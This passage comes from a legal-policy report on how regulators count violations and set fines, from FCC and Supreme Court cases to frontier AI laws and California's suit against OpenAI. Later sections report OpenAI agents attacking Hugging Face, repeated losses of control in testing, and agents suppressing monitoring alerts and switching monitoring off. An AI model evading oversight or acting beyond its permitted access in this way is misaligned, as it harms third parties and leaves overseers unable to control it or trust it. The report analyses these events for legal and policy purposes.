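| Each subscriber, at the statutory maximum | Tens of millions | Tens of trillions of dollars or more |

The FCC set the precedent for large counts in a 2014 case against two small phone companies, TerraCom and YourTel, when it treated each of about 305,000 exposed customer records as a violation. It proposed a penalty of $10 million and settled for $3.5 million. Nathan Simington, who dissented from the AT&T order as an FCC commissioner, called this kind of counting a "novel legal ontology". Such objections are also relevant to product rules, because the FCC has warned sellers of unapproved devices that it may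 start counting units sold instead of models, according to a newsletter from the law firm WBK (2024).

Two appeals courts accepted the FCC's count, and one called it "reasonable". T-Mobile's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to rule that courts must decide the number of violations without deferring to the agency. It also attacks the theory that the FCC could count each subscriber as a violation. T-Mobile had 79.7 million subscribers, so the maximum fine would be about $163 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. The petition is one side's argument, but its arithmetic is right, and a cap on the fine per violation doesn't constrain an agency that can choose any unit to count after the event.

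### Fines without a jury

The carriers also cited *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) to argue that the FCC could not fine them without a jury. The SEC had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors, tried the case before its own judge, and ordered a $300,000 civil penalty. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the Seventh Amendment, which preserves jury trials in civil suits, entitled him to a jury. It reasoned that securities fraud closely resembles the old common-law claim of fraud, and that a civil penalty is meant to punish, which is traditionally a matter for the courts.

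In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the FCC's procedure from the SEC's by eight votes to one in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026). The SEC could collect its penalties directly, for example by taking part of a person's wages, without a jury ever considering the facts. By contrast, an FCC order binds nobody until the government wins a jury trial.

For a well-funded company, refusing to pay has advantages beyond the delay. In the trial that follows a refusal, the court reviews the FCC's legal conclusions as well as its facts, so the company can again dispute whether it committed one violation or 84. If it pays and appeals instead, as the carriers did, it gets the more deferential review that upheld the count. The FCC also can't use an unpaid order against the company in later proceedings, although it can prove the underlying facts again. Contesting the original notice carries little risk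 too, since the law doesn't let the FCC raise the amount after issuing it.

Justice Thomas dissented because the orders had told the carriers to pay within 30 days, and when they paid, no carrier had ever had a jury trial in a collection suit. The majority left open whether the orders had misled the carriers. By August 2026, all three remaining carriers (T-Mobile had merged with Sprint) were asking courts for refunds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Seeking Refund on FCC Location Data Fine* (2026).

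After the two rulings, a federal agency that wants to punish fraud must settle, sue in court, or issue an order that it can't enforce by itself. The law is less clear on technical duties that don't derive from common law. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court let the federal workplace safety agency impose fines without a jury, and *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision. The Seventh Amendment doesn't bind state courts, and California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury when the state seeks penalties under its main consumer laws.

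### Leaflets and conversations in California

California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state relies on in its suit against OpenAI, caps the penalty at $2,500 per violation but doesn't define a violation, so courts choose a way of counting that suits the case. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, the state's Supreme Court counted one violation for each customer who heard false statements, however many that customer heard. In 2017 an appeals court approved counting violations by the day against the online retailer Overstock for misleading price comparisons, which produced a penalty of about $6.8 million.

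*People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) went much further. The company's subsidiary Ethicon sold pelvic mesh, a surgical implant for women, and the state accused it of hiding serious complications from doctors and patients. The trial judge mostly counted copies of messages, such as the instructions packed with each device and the brochures that sales staff handed out. The judge found 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of a separate false advertising law, and set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, for a total of $344 million.

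The appeals court accepted the count of written materials without requiring the state to show that each copy had misled somebody. But it struck out about 33,600 violations for sales conversations, reducing the penalty to $302 million, because the state had no evidence of what the sales staff had said.

Written materials suit this kind of count because the company's own records show how many it distributed. But a company can reduce its exposure by making the same claims aloud. Counting the doctors the sales staff visited would have avoided this, provided the state could prove that the staff gave them all a misleading pitch.

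### When a total becomes unconstitutional

The Eighth Amendment bans excessive fines, and the Supreme Court first struck down a penalty on that ground in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian had tried to fly out of Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was lawful, and he could have taken it abroad legally by filling in a form. The law required him to forfeit the whole amount. The Court held, five to four, that this was "grossly disproportional" to the offence, since the failure to report had caused little harm and the sentencing guidelines allowed a fine of at most $5,000.

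The ruling matters for corporate reporting duties because Bajakajian's offence was also a failure to report. A company that files late and harms nobody can make the same argument against a penalty made up of thousands of small counts. The argument is weaker if the missing information could have prevented serious harm, or if voters needed it, as the Washington court held when it upheld the $18 million fine on the Grocery Manufacturers Association.

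*Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) applied the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines to the states. Police had seized Tyson Timbs's $42,000 Land Rover after he sold a small amount of heroin, an offence with a maximum fine of $10,000. The Supreme Court didn't decide whether the seizure was excessive, and an Indiana court later returned the car.

Neither decision settled whether a court must consider the offender's ability to pay. Some state courts do, including California's, which also weigh the offender's blameworthiness, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, and the penalties in similar laws. For a rich company, ability to pay usually supports a larger fine. The appeals court in the pelvic mesh case noted that Johnson & Johnson had a net worth of $70.4 billion, so the $302 million penalty was less than half of one percent of the company's net worth.

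Courts also disagree about whether to judge the total or each fine separately. Dami Hospitality, a small Colorado motel company, went years without workers' compensation insurance, and the state's daily fines added up to $841,200. In 2019 the Colorado Supreme Court held that judges should compare each day's fine with that day's offence, while taking ability to pay into account. A rich company would struggle to win under that test, because each fine is small. In Meta's case, by contrast, three Washington justices accepted the count of 822 violations and still found the total excessive.

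The ban on excessive fines doesn't cover damages in private suits, so it wouldn't have helped White Castle. The constitutional guarantee of due process sets a looser limit on those damages. In 2022 a federal appeals court relied on it when it told a trial judge to reconsider a $925 million award against the marketing company ViSalus, which was $500 for each of about 1.85 million illegal automated calls.

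### Robocalls and the money that never arrives

The FCC's penalties for illegal automated calls are among the largest it has ordered. It usually charges $1,000 for each call its staff have verified and ignores the rest. This keeps the count provable, and even a small sample can produce a very large fine. The FCC verified 80,000 calls by Adrian Abramovich, a Florida telemarketer, and 150,000 of the roughly one billion calls made by a Texas operation. It then added 50% to each total, bringing the fines to $120 million and $225 million.

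The FCC collects very little of this money. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that the agency had ordered $208.4 million in robocall penalties since 2015 and had collected $6,790, or about 0.003%. The callers often have few assets or operate through companies they can close, and the Justice Department has to decide that suing to collect is worth its time. It sued Scott Rhodes, who had made thousands of harassing calls, and won a judgment for the full $9.9 million in 2024, three years after the FCC's order, though the government can collect only what he owns.

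Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received almost 10,000 calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged Democrats not to vote. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, had made them appear to come from a local Democrat's number. The FCC fined him $6 million for the false caller identification, or more than $600 a call. A jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025, and he told the Associated Press that he would not pay the fine. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, settled for $1 million.

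Among solvent companies, the phone carriers paid in full, and the satellite television company Dish Network agreed in 2020 to pay $210 million over millions of telemarketing calls. A high count can therefore deter a company with assets and a reputation to protect, but it hardly affects a caller who expects never to pay. For such callers, pursuing the phone companies that carry the calls is more useful.

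### Choosing the unit

The statute should define what counts as one violation instead of leaving it to the agency or the judge. The count should rise as the wrong gets worse, and it shouldn't depend on how the company stores its files or how many people ask to see them. Counting days suits a missed deadline, because only the delay grows. Counting the people affected suits a leak or a deception, as long as the company's records identify them. Documents are a poor unit unless each one reaches a different reader, as the mesh brochures mostly did.

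The amount charged per violation has to suit what is being counted. For the leak in the first table, $20 per user plus $2,500 per day gives a fine of $4.075 million, just above the $4 million needed to cancel the gain. If the same leak had exposed only 200 users, the fine would be $79,000. The daily charge gives the company a reason to close the leak quickly even after all the users' details are exposed, and the Illinois amendment does not. A flat $2,500 per user would bring the fine for the larger leak to $500 million, and a judge would have to cut it by more than 99% to reach a sensible figure.

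An overall ceiling is still necessary, because a company with 100 million users could face $2 billion in fines at $20 per user. A percentage of turnover or a multiple of the gain works better than a fixed sum, which would bring back the low cap. The ceiling should apply to each course of conduct, and the statute should state whether one decision that affects many people is a single course. Otherwise the parties will argue about it, as AT&T and the FCC did.

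If the penalty is larger for knowing violations, the statute should let proof of one knowing decision cover every violation that follows from it. Otherwise, a company could demand separate proof that it acted knowingly for each of 200,000 users.

The French regulator's preference for fines that companies can't predict is a reason to let judges vary the amount of a fine, but not the number of violations. Companies can safely be allowed to predict that number if the minimum fine is already large enough to deter them.

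## What penalties do frontier AI rules carry now?

Three US states and the EU have set fines for developers of the most capable AI models. The states cap fines per violation but don't define a violation, so arguments about how to count violations are likely to come up again there. The EU bases its fines on a share of turnover.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 101 |
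|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be fined | Large frontier developers: over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers, on the same thresholds | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations |
| Punished acts | Not publishing or sending a compliant document, not reporting an incident, breaking its own framework, false statements | Largely the same | Largely the same, plus a duty to have independent audits from 2028 | Breaking the Act's rules for these models, withholding documents, information or access, ignoring a required measure |
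| State of mind | None, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt | Follows California | Follows California | Intention or negligence |
| Cap | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Unit | Violation, undefined | Violation, undefined | Violation, undefined | Infringement, with no count of days or documents |
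| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |

From January 2027, a single late report could break all three state laws. The company with $10 billion in revenue could then be fined up to $3 million, or $7 million if it had already broken the New York and Illinois acts once. Its European maximum is $300 million. For any company with turnover below €500 million, the European maximum is €15 million, because that is more than 3% of its turnover. A developer that has just crossed the states' revenue threshold therefore faces a European maximum at least fifteen times California's.

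The EU's maximum fine is higher than California's, but its duties aren't always broader. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its harmful results, so falsified logs that hurt nobody might not be reportable under it, while California requires a report within 15 days.

The word "subsequent" in the New York and Illinois caps is open to interpretation. Suppose an attorney general sues over ten late reports at once. If every violation after the first counts as subsequent, the maximum is $28 million. If a violation is subsequent only when it follows a judgment on an earlier one, the maximum is $10 million. Washington State's second case against Meta did not raise this question, because Meta had already paid a penalty.

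Only the EU rules fine a developer for obstructing the regulator. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company that gives the Commission incomplete information risks the same 3% fine as one that breaks a safety duty. A US attorney general who gets an incomplete answer to a subpoena has to ask a court to enforce it, and the company pays nothing extra in the meantime. Appealing is also riskier in the EU, because its Court of Justice can increase a fine under Article 101 as well as cancel or reduce it, whereas the FCC can't raise a forfeiture after its first notice.

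### Reading the fault words

California's penalty clause, in the text on Public.Law, applies to a developer that "fails to" publish, report or comply. The clause does not qualify "fails to" with a word such as "knowingly", so strict liability applies to missing documents as well as late reports. Published documents must also be "compliant", so a framework that lacks a required part counts as a failure.

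The same strictness applies to the framework, which the developer writes itself. A company that promises to test every model before its staff use it breaks the law if it forgets even once. But if it then tells the public that it kept the promise, the false statement is exempt as long as the company believed it and had good reason to.

An early dispute shows how hard it can be to prove even a strict-liability breach. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI had given the model that rating but released it without the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". Good faith would be no defence,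 but OpenAI's reading of the framework might be, because the state can't prove a breach until a court decides what the framework required.

A court could resolve the ambiguity in the state's favour, since judges in contract cases often read an unclear term against whoever drafted it. But judges also tend to read penalty statutes narrowly, which would favour OpenAI and give developers a reason to write vague frameworks. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and he has not announced a case over the model.

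A developer that relies on the exemption for false statements may also have to prove that it applies, because California courts generally put that burden on the party claiming an exception. If they do so here, the developer would have to show what its staff believed and why, and the state could ask for the messages behind that belief. With intent requirements, the side that needs the evidence usually doesn't hold it, but in this case the developer would.

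The definition of catastrophic risk also contains a fault term. The bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defines it as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Foreseeability is a concept from negligence law. A developer that publishes a false account of a danger nobody could have foreseen has therefore not made a false statement about catastrophic risk, whatever its motives. This is a real limit on a duty that otherwise looks strict, because AI systems often fail in ways their developers did not expect.

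New York's original bill banned only false statements that a developer made "knowingly". The amended act follows California's wording, so New York has less to prove about accuracy than under the original bill, though the fines are smaller.

In the EU, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently", the same wording that applies to GDPR fines. If EU judges read those words as they did in the Deutsche Wohnen case, fault will be easy for the Commission to show. The wording also covers careless answers to the Commission's questions.

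Texas, by contrast, has AI bans that apply only when a company acts with intent. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. A discriminatory result is not enough by itself to prove that intent. California's attorney general can ask a judge to order a developer to file a late report even if the fine is zero, but Texas's attorney general has no violation of these bans to stop unless the company had the required intent.

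Texas's penalties are also low. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix the problem. After that the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have cured, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, and up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues. The act is unlikely to affect large developers, since few of them build a chatbot in order to encourage suicide. It mostly applies to people who build tools for openly harmful purposes, whose intent is not hard to prove. Texas obtained its $1.4 billion from Meta under a biometric law that does not require such a purpose.

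### How the sums fell

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, was the first serious attempt to fine frontier developers and was much more ambitious. It capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30% for later violations. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the lowest possible caps were $10 million and $30 million. For a $1 billion training run, they would have been $100 million and $300 million.

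That formula resembles a turnover-based fine, but it grows with the size of the project instead of the company, so it would reach a start-up that had raised billions and sold nothing. The state could also estimate the fine from market prices for cloud computing, without seeing the company's accounts. The formula's drawback is that developers who train an equally dangerous model for less money risk a smaller fine.

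SB 1047 was narrower than SB 53 in one way, because its large fines would have applied only to violations that killed or injured someone, damaged or stole property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A late report that hurt nobody would have drawn no fine under that clause. SB 53 allows fines even when a violation causes no harm, though its cap is far lower.

Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of opposing the state bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a computing threshold.

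New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with flat caps on fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts SB 1047 would have set for a model that cost $100 million to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the caps dropped to $1 million and $3 million. SB 53's maximum fine also fell by a factor of ten before the bill passed, from $10 million to $1 million.

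Lawmakers reduced developers' duties as well as the fines. The original RAISE Act banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the amendment removed the ban. SB 53 no longer requires independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. According to the Assembly committee, changes to SB 53 also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually do harm, and replaced public disclosure of developers' assessments of risks from internal use with confidential summaries for the state.

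The best defence of the smaller fines is that the laws now in force mainly require documents and reports. By contrast, SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act set a standard for how safe developers had to be, and a $30 million fine for endangering the public is not obviously excessive. A legislature that expects to learn good practice from the companies has reason not to threaten them with ruinous fines over early drafts. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while lawmakers are still unsure which rules would work, and warns that acting too early can entrench bad policy.

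The weak point in this defence is that SB 53 also punishes a developer for breaking its own framework, which may contain substantive promises about testing and security. The same $1 million cap applies to a missing web page and to the release of a model that failed its safety tests. The penalty must depend on the severity of the violation but cannot exceed the cap.

The cut was at least partly political. The committee lists it among changes made to answer opponents, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. According to the committee, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill even after the amendments, and the state's Chamber of Commerce wanted further changes. Anthropic and a coalition of labour and safety groups supported the bill, although some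 of the groups may not have had time to react to amendments only days old.

Opponents also argued that developers need one national standard and that state rules would drive them away. The threat to leave was never very credible for SB 53, because the companies it covers earn more than $500 million a year and publishing a safety framework is a small expense for them. The threat was more plausible for SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care over what their models could do.

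In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which reopened the argument. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, told Pho that the governor should have kept the earlier one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, now wanted it tightened. A company in the middle of an investigation has obvious reasons to ask for this, and stricter reporting duties would add little to its legal exposure if the cap stayed at $1 million.

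### What Congress has proposed

The largest American fines for frontier developers exist only in bills. On 23 July 2026, Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the sponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require safety frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

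The bill sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. For the report that was 30 days late, the penalty could reach $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. Unlike the state caps, the maximum would keep growing with the delay, and after 300 days it would pass the EU's ceiling for the same company.

A developer that wilfully defied an emergency order under the bill would face up to $10 million a day and criminal liability. In a criminal case the government would have to prove wilfulness beyond reasonable doubt, but an order makes that easier because it tells a named company what to do and by when. A company that received the order and carried on can hardly claim that it misunderstood the law, though it could still argue that it was trying to comply. Putting the highest intent requirement on this duty therefore makes enforcement only slightly harder.

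If the bill displaced the state laws, developers would face one large daily penalty instead of three small caps. Whether the public gained would depend on who enforced it. The collapse in SEC cases against listed companies suggests that a federal administration might sometimes prefer to leave a company alone, while California's elected attorney general can still sue. A federal law that left state enforcement in place would avoid that risk, but it would give up much of the uniformity that attracts the industry.

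Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes two Democratic proposals released on the same day. A House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" risks. The House draft matters because the New York and Illinois acts bar private suits, and because damages would not be capped at $1 million.

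None of this was law in early December 2026. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of them had duties on transparency, incidents and outside audits, which fits the FRONTIER Act. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

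### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in the first large state case over a frontier developer's loss of control. The case rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, which the complaint's title page cites, and not on SB 53, the state's frontier AI law.

State officials said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho, and the law's definitions explain why. A loss of control or theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that means a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. In this attack, about 700 AI agents spent two and a half days inside another company's systems, and nobody was hurt. If the incident was not reportable, OpenAI can't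 have broken the law by failing to report it.

SB 53's remaining category, which covers the falsified logs in the earlier example, may fit something OpenAI disclosed in October. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that the company had found that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Whether OpenAI had to report this depends on how much it raised the risk of a catastrophe, and the developer judges that first. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The first annual summary isn't due until January 2027, and it will name no companies.

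The state could have invoked the other duties in SB 53. The California Attorney General alleges in the complaint that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and gave the public misleading assurances about its safeguards. SB 53 punishes almost exactly these acts, provided the policies were part of the published framework and the statements concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

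The older laws have no threshold of 50 deaths and no exemption for statements made in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a business practice is illegal if it is unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public. The law also covers conduct from before 2026, and it lets a judge order a company to change its practices and return money, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a penalty. The state can still use a breach of SB 53 in such a case, because breaking another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice, but the breach would then prove a $2,500 violation instead of a $1 million one.

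In its public nuisance claim, the state argues that OpenAI's experiments put anyone with a connected computer at risk. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that a whole community shares. It has no fixed penalty, but a judge can order the defendant to remove the danger at its own expense, which can cost far more than a fine. In 2014 a California judge ordered three former makers of lead paint to put $1.15 billion into a fund for cleaning up homes. An appeal reduced the scope of the clean-up, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

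In that case, the courts required proof that the paint companies had promoted their product for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. This may be another reason why the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing models without enough safeguards. The complaint also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which amounts to a charge of carelessness. Carelessness is easier to prove, and the state could win on either charge.

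Nuisance claims against product makers are uncertain, however. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021 because it thought the state had stretched nuisance law too far. California's courts have been more receptive to such claims, but OpenAI can argue that its testing is a private activity and that most of the harm the state fears hasn't happened.

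### What the penalties could add up to

OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of its agents in testing more than 80 times, and it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua. The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and it has named two, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the maximum would be

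80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than half of what SB 53 allows for a single violation. A different unit changes the total enormously.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each incident that OpenAI did not disclose publicly | 53 | $265,000 |
| Each incident | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | About 700 | $3.5 million |
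| Each customer who received a misleading promise about safety | 1 million, for illustration | $5 billion |

The last row has the strongest support in case law, since California courts have counted customers who heard a false statement and copies of misleading leaflets. It also fits the deception claim better than it fits the attack, which deceived no customer. But the state would have to show which statements reached which people, and a judge would certainly cut a total in the billions. Counting agents looks arbitrary, because a developer could run the same attack with fewer agents and owe less.

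Each incident counts as a violation only if the loss of control broke the law, and the state has yet to prove that any did. The gap between 80 and 27 does not by itself show deception, because no law required OpenAI to publish every incident and the other 53 may have been minor. Those 53 matter mainly because they contrast with the company's assurances that it ran its experiments under strict control. The complaint gives no definite account of how serious they were because, according to the state, OpenAI refused to give details.

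California also left out a false advertising claim that could have raised the total. In the pelvic mesh case, the state won penalties under both the Unfair Competition Law and the false advertising law, which has its own $2,500 maximum. The title page of the OpenAI complaint doesn't cite the advertising law.

The other remedies may matter more than the penalties, but most are hard to apply. Restitution wouldn't cover Hugging Face's losses, because Hugging Face paid OpenAI nothing. To make OpenAI surrender its profits, someone would have to work out what it earned by testing carelessly. The most likely gain is a few weeks saved in developing a model, which have no market price of their own. The remaining remedy, a court order to slow or isolate experiments, could cost OpenAI far more than $400,000 and would take effect before the next incident instead of after it.

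OpenAI has not conceded any of this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. The company has also said the July incident didn't affect customer data or service availability.

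METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). This is some evidence of common practice, which would help OpenAI if a court had to decide whether it was negligent. It would help less against the deception claim, because what other labs did has no bearing on whether OpenAI's own assurances were true.

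### Other enforcement

The suit came four months after the attack, which is fast compared with the cases against Meta and Google. Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. Other regulators have mostly asked questions so far. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, a group of state attorneys general said that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, and demanded information. California sued under the same kind of general statutes, and most states in the group have no frontier AI law to use instead.

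Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the FTC is also stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Since the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, the most likely result is an order that makes later violations expensive, as Facebook's did. The article also mentions a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump has set out for AI companies. A voluntary framework carries no fine, but a company that broke a public promise to follow it would give the FTC a deception case.

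At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users, Boone reports. Florida's suit names chief executive Sam Altman and five OpenAI entities, according to PPC Land. The suit combines the consumer protection claim with negligence, strict liability and nuisance, so the state can still win on another count if it can't prove the fault its penalty statute requires.

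The European Commission had announced no fine under Article 101 by early December 2026, four months after it gained the power. A fast fine was always unlikely because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. It must also take into account any commitments the company has made under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, so companies that signed the code may get smaller fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office can already demand documents and test a model itself, and a developer that refuses either request risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover, even if no one has proved the model unsafe.

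## Do heavier penalties make companies hide problems?

Most violations of the state AI laws come to light, if at all, through the developer's own reports, documents or staff. If an incident happened because a developer skipped a test it had promised in its framework, reporting the incident would reveal the skipped test. A larger fine for skipping the test gives the developer a stronger reason to keep quiet. Opponents of large fines can therefore argue that low caps encourage companies to report, but that argument works only if a company pays the same fine whether it reports a violation or gets caught.

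### When reporting is cheaper than silence

Suppose a company has broken a rule and nobody outside knows. If it reports the violation, it pays a fine F_r. If it stays silent, it pays a fine F_s with probability p, the chance that the state finds out and collects. A company that cares only about money reports if

F_r < p × F_s

The table uses the one-in-four chance from the earlier examples.

| Fine after a report | Fine without a report | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
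|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 | Silence, by $75,000 |
| $1 million | $1 million | $250,000 | Silence, by $750,000 |
| $40 million | $40 million | $10 million | Silence, by $30 million |
| $8 million | $40 million | $10 million | Reporting, by $2 million |

If a company faces the same fine whether it reports a problem or hides it, raising the fine gives it more reason to hide the problem. But lowering the fine never makes reporting cheaper, because a hidden problem may go undiscovered. Reporting can be cheaper only if the fine for a hidden problem is higher than the fine for a reported one.

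The discount can also be too generous. If the violation earned $10 million, a company could break the rule, report it, pay $8 million and keep the rest. The fine after a report must therefore be at least the gain, G:

G ≤ F_r < p × F_s

Fining a company $10 million if it reports a violation and $44 million if it doesn't would meet both conditions. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard economic model of enforcement and found that the state saves the cost of catching violators who report, while those violators face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. If the reduced fine is close to the expected fine for staying silent, the incentive to obey the law hardly changes.

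A company that reports a violation may lose business as well as pay a fine. If news of the violation would lose it $5 million in business, however the news came out, the highest fine at which it would still report falls from $11 million to $7.25 million. Keeping reports confidential reduces this loss, which is one argument for California's decision to exempt incident reports from its public records law.

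The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) fines companies for failing to report an incident, so a prompt report carries no fine by itself. But the report may reveal that the company violated its own framework, which can be fined. The law offers no reduced penalty for self-reporting, although a court might treat a reported violation as less severe. If the state always collected the maximum, a company that reported would pay $1 million for the framework violation, while one that stayed silent would risk $2 million because the missing report is a second violation. Reporting would then be cheaper only if the chance of discovery were above one in two. In New York and Illinois, where a later violation can cost $3 million, silence could risk $4 million, so reporting would be cheaper if the chance of discovery were above one in four.

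A report can also help the state sue under older laws. California's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on the gap between the incidents the company admitted to investigators and those it had published. OpenAI admitted these incidents during an investigation, not in a voluntary report, but other developers may still conclude that disclosing incidents increases their legal risk.

### Monitoring and heavier fines

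A company can also avoid having anything to report by not looking for problems. In the earlier example of an internal review, a flat penalty with no intent requirement removed the reason to avoid the review, because the memo mattered only as evidence of intent. But strict liability can still discourage monitoring, as Arlen (1994) argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, because monitoring prevents some violations but makes the rest easier for the state to find.

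Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give an example. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the state detects each violation with a chance of one in five. With monitoring, only three do, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. If F is the fine for each violation, the company's expected fines are

without monitoring: 5 × 1/5 × F = F

with monitoring: 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F

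With these numbers, the company does better without monitoring whatever the fine, and a larger fine widens the difference. But if monitoring cut the violations to two and raised the chance of detection only to one in three, expected fines would fall to two thirds of F, and a larger fine would encourage monitoring.

The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding how closely to watch its AI agents. Closer monitoring lets engineers prevent some incidents and leaves a record of the others. Heavier fines should lead to more monitoring if engineers can fix most of what they find, but could lead to less if monitoring mostly produces evidence of faults they can't fix.

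Arlen and Kraakman prefer a high fine that falls, but not to zero, if the company monitors and reports. If the company in their first example paid half the fine when it monitored, its expected fines would be 0.75F, and monitoring would save money if it cost less than a quarter of F. A larger F would then strengthen the incentive to monitor. They keep some liability even for careful companies because a company that could escape all of it would have less reason to prevent harm in other ways. The main weakness is that a court or regulator has to judge what good monitoring looks like, which is hard in a new industry.

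### Evidence from leniency programmes

The SEC's cases against firms that failed to keep messages combined large fines with leniency for firms that came forward. In September 2024 the agency charged 12 firms, according to the SEC's *Eleven Firms to Pay More Than $88 Million Combined* (2024). Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank, reported itself and paid nothing, although its senior leaders had also used unapproved messages. Canaccord and Regions also reported themselves and paid $1.25 million and $750,000. Two groups that did not report themselves, Stifel and Invesco, paid $35 million each.

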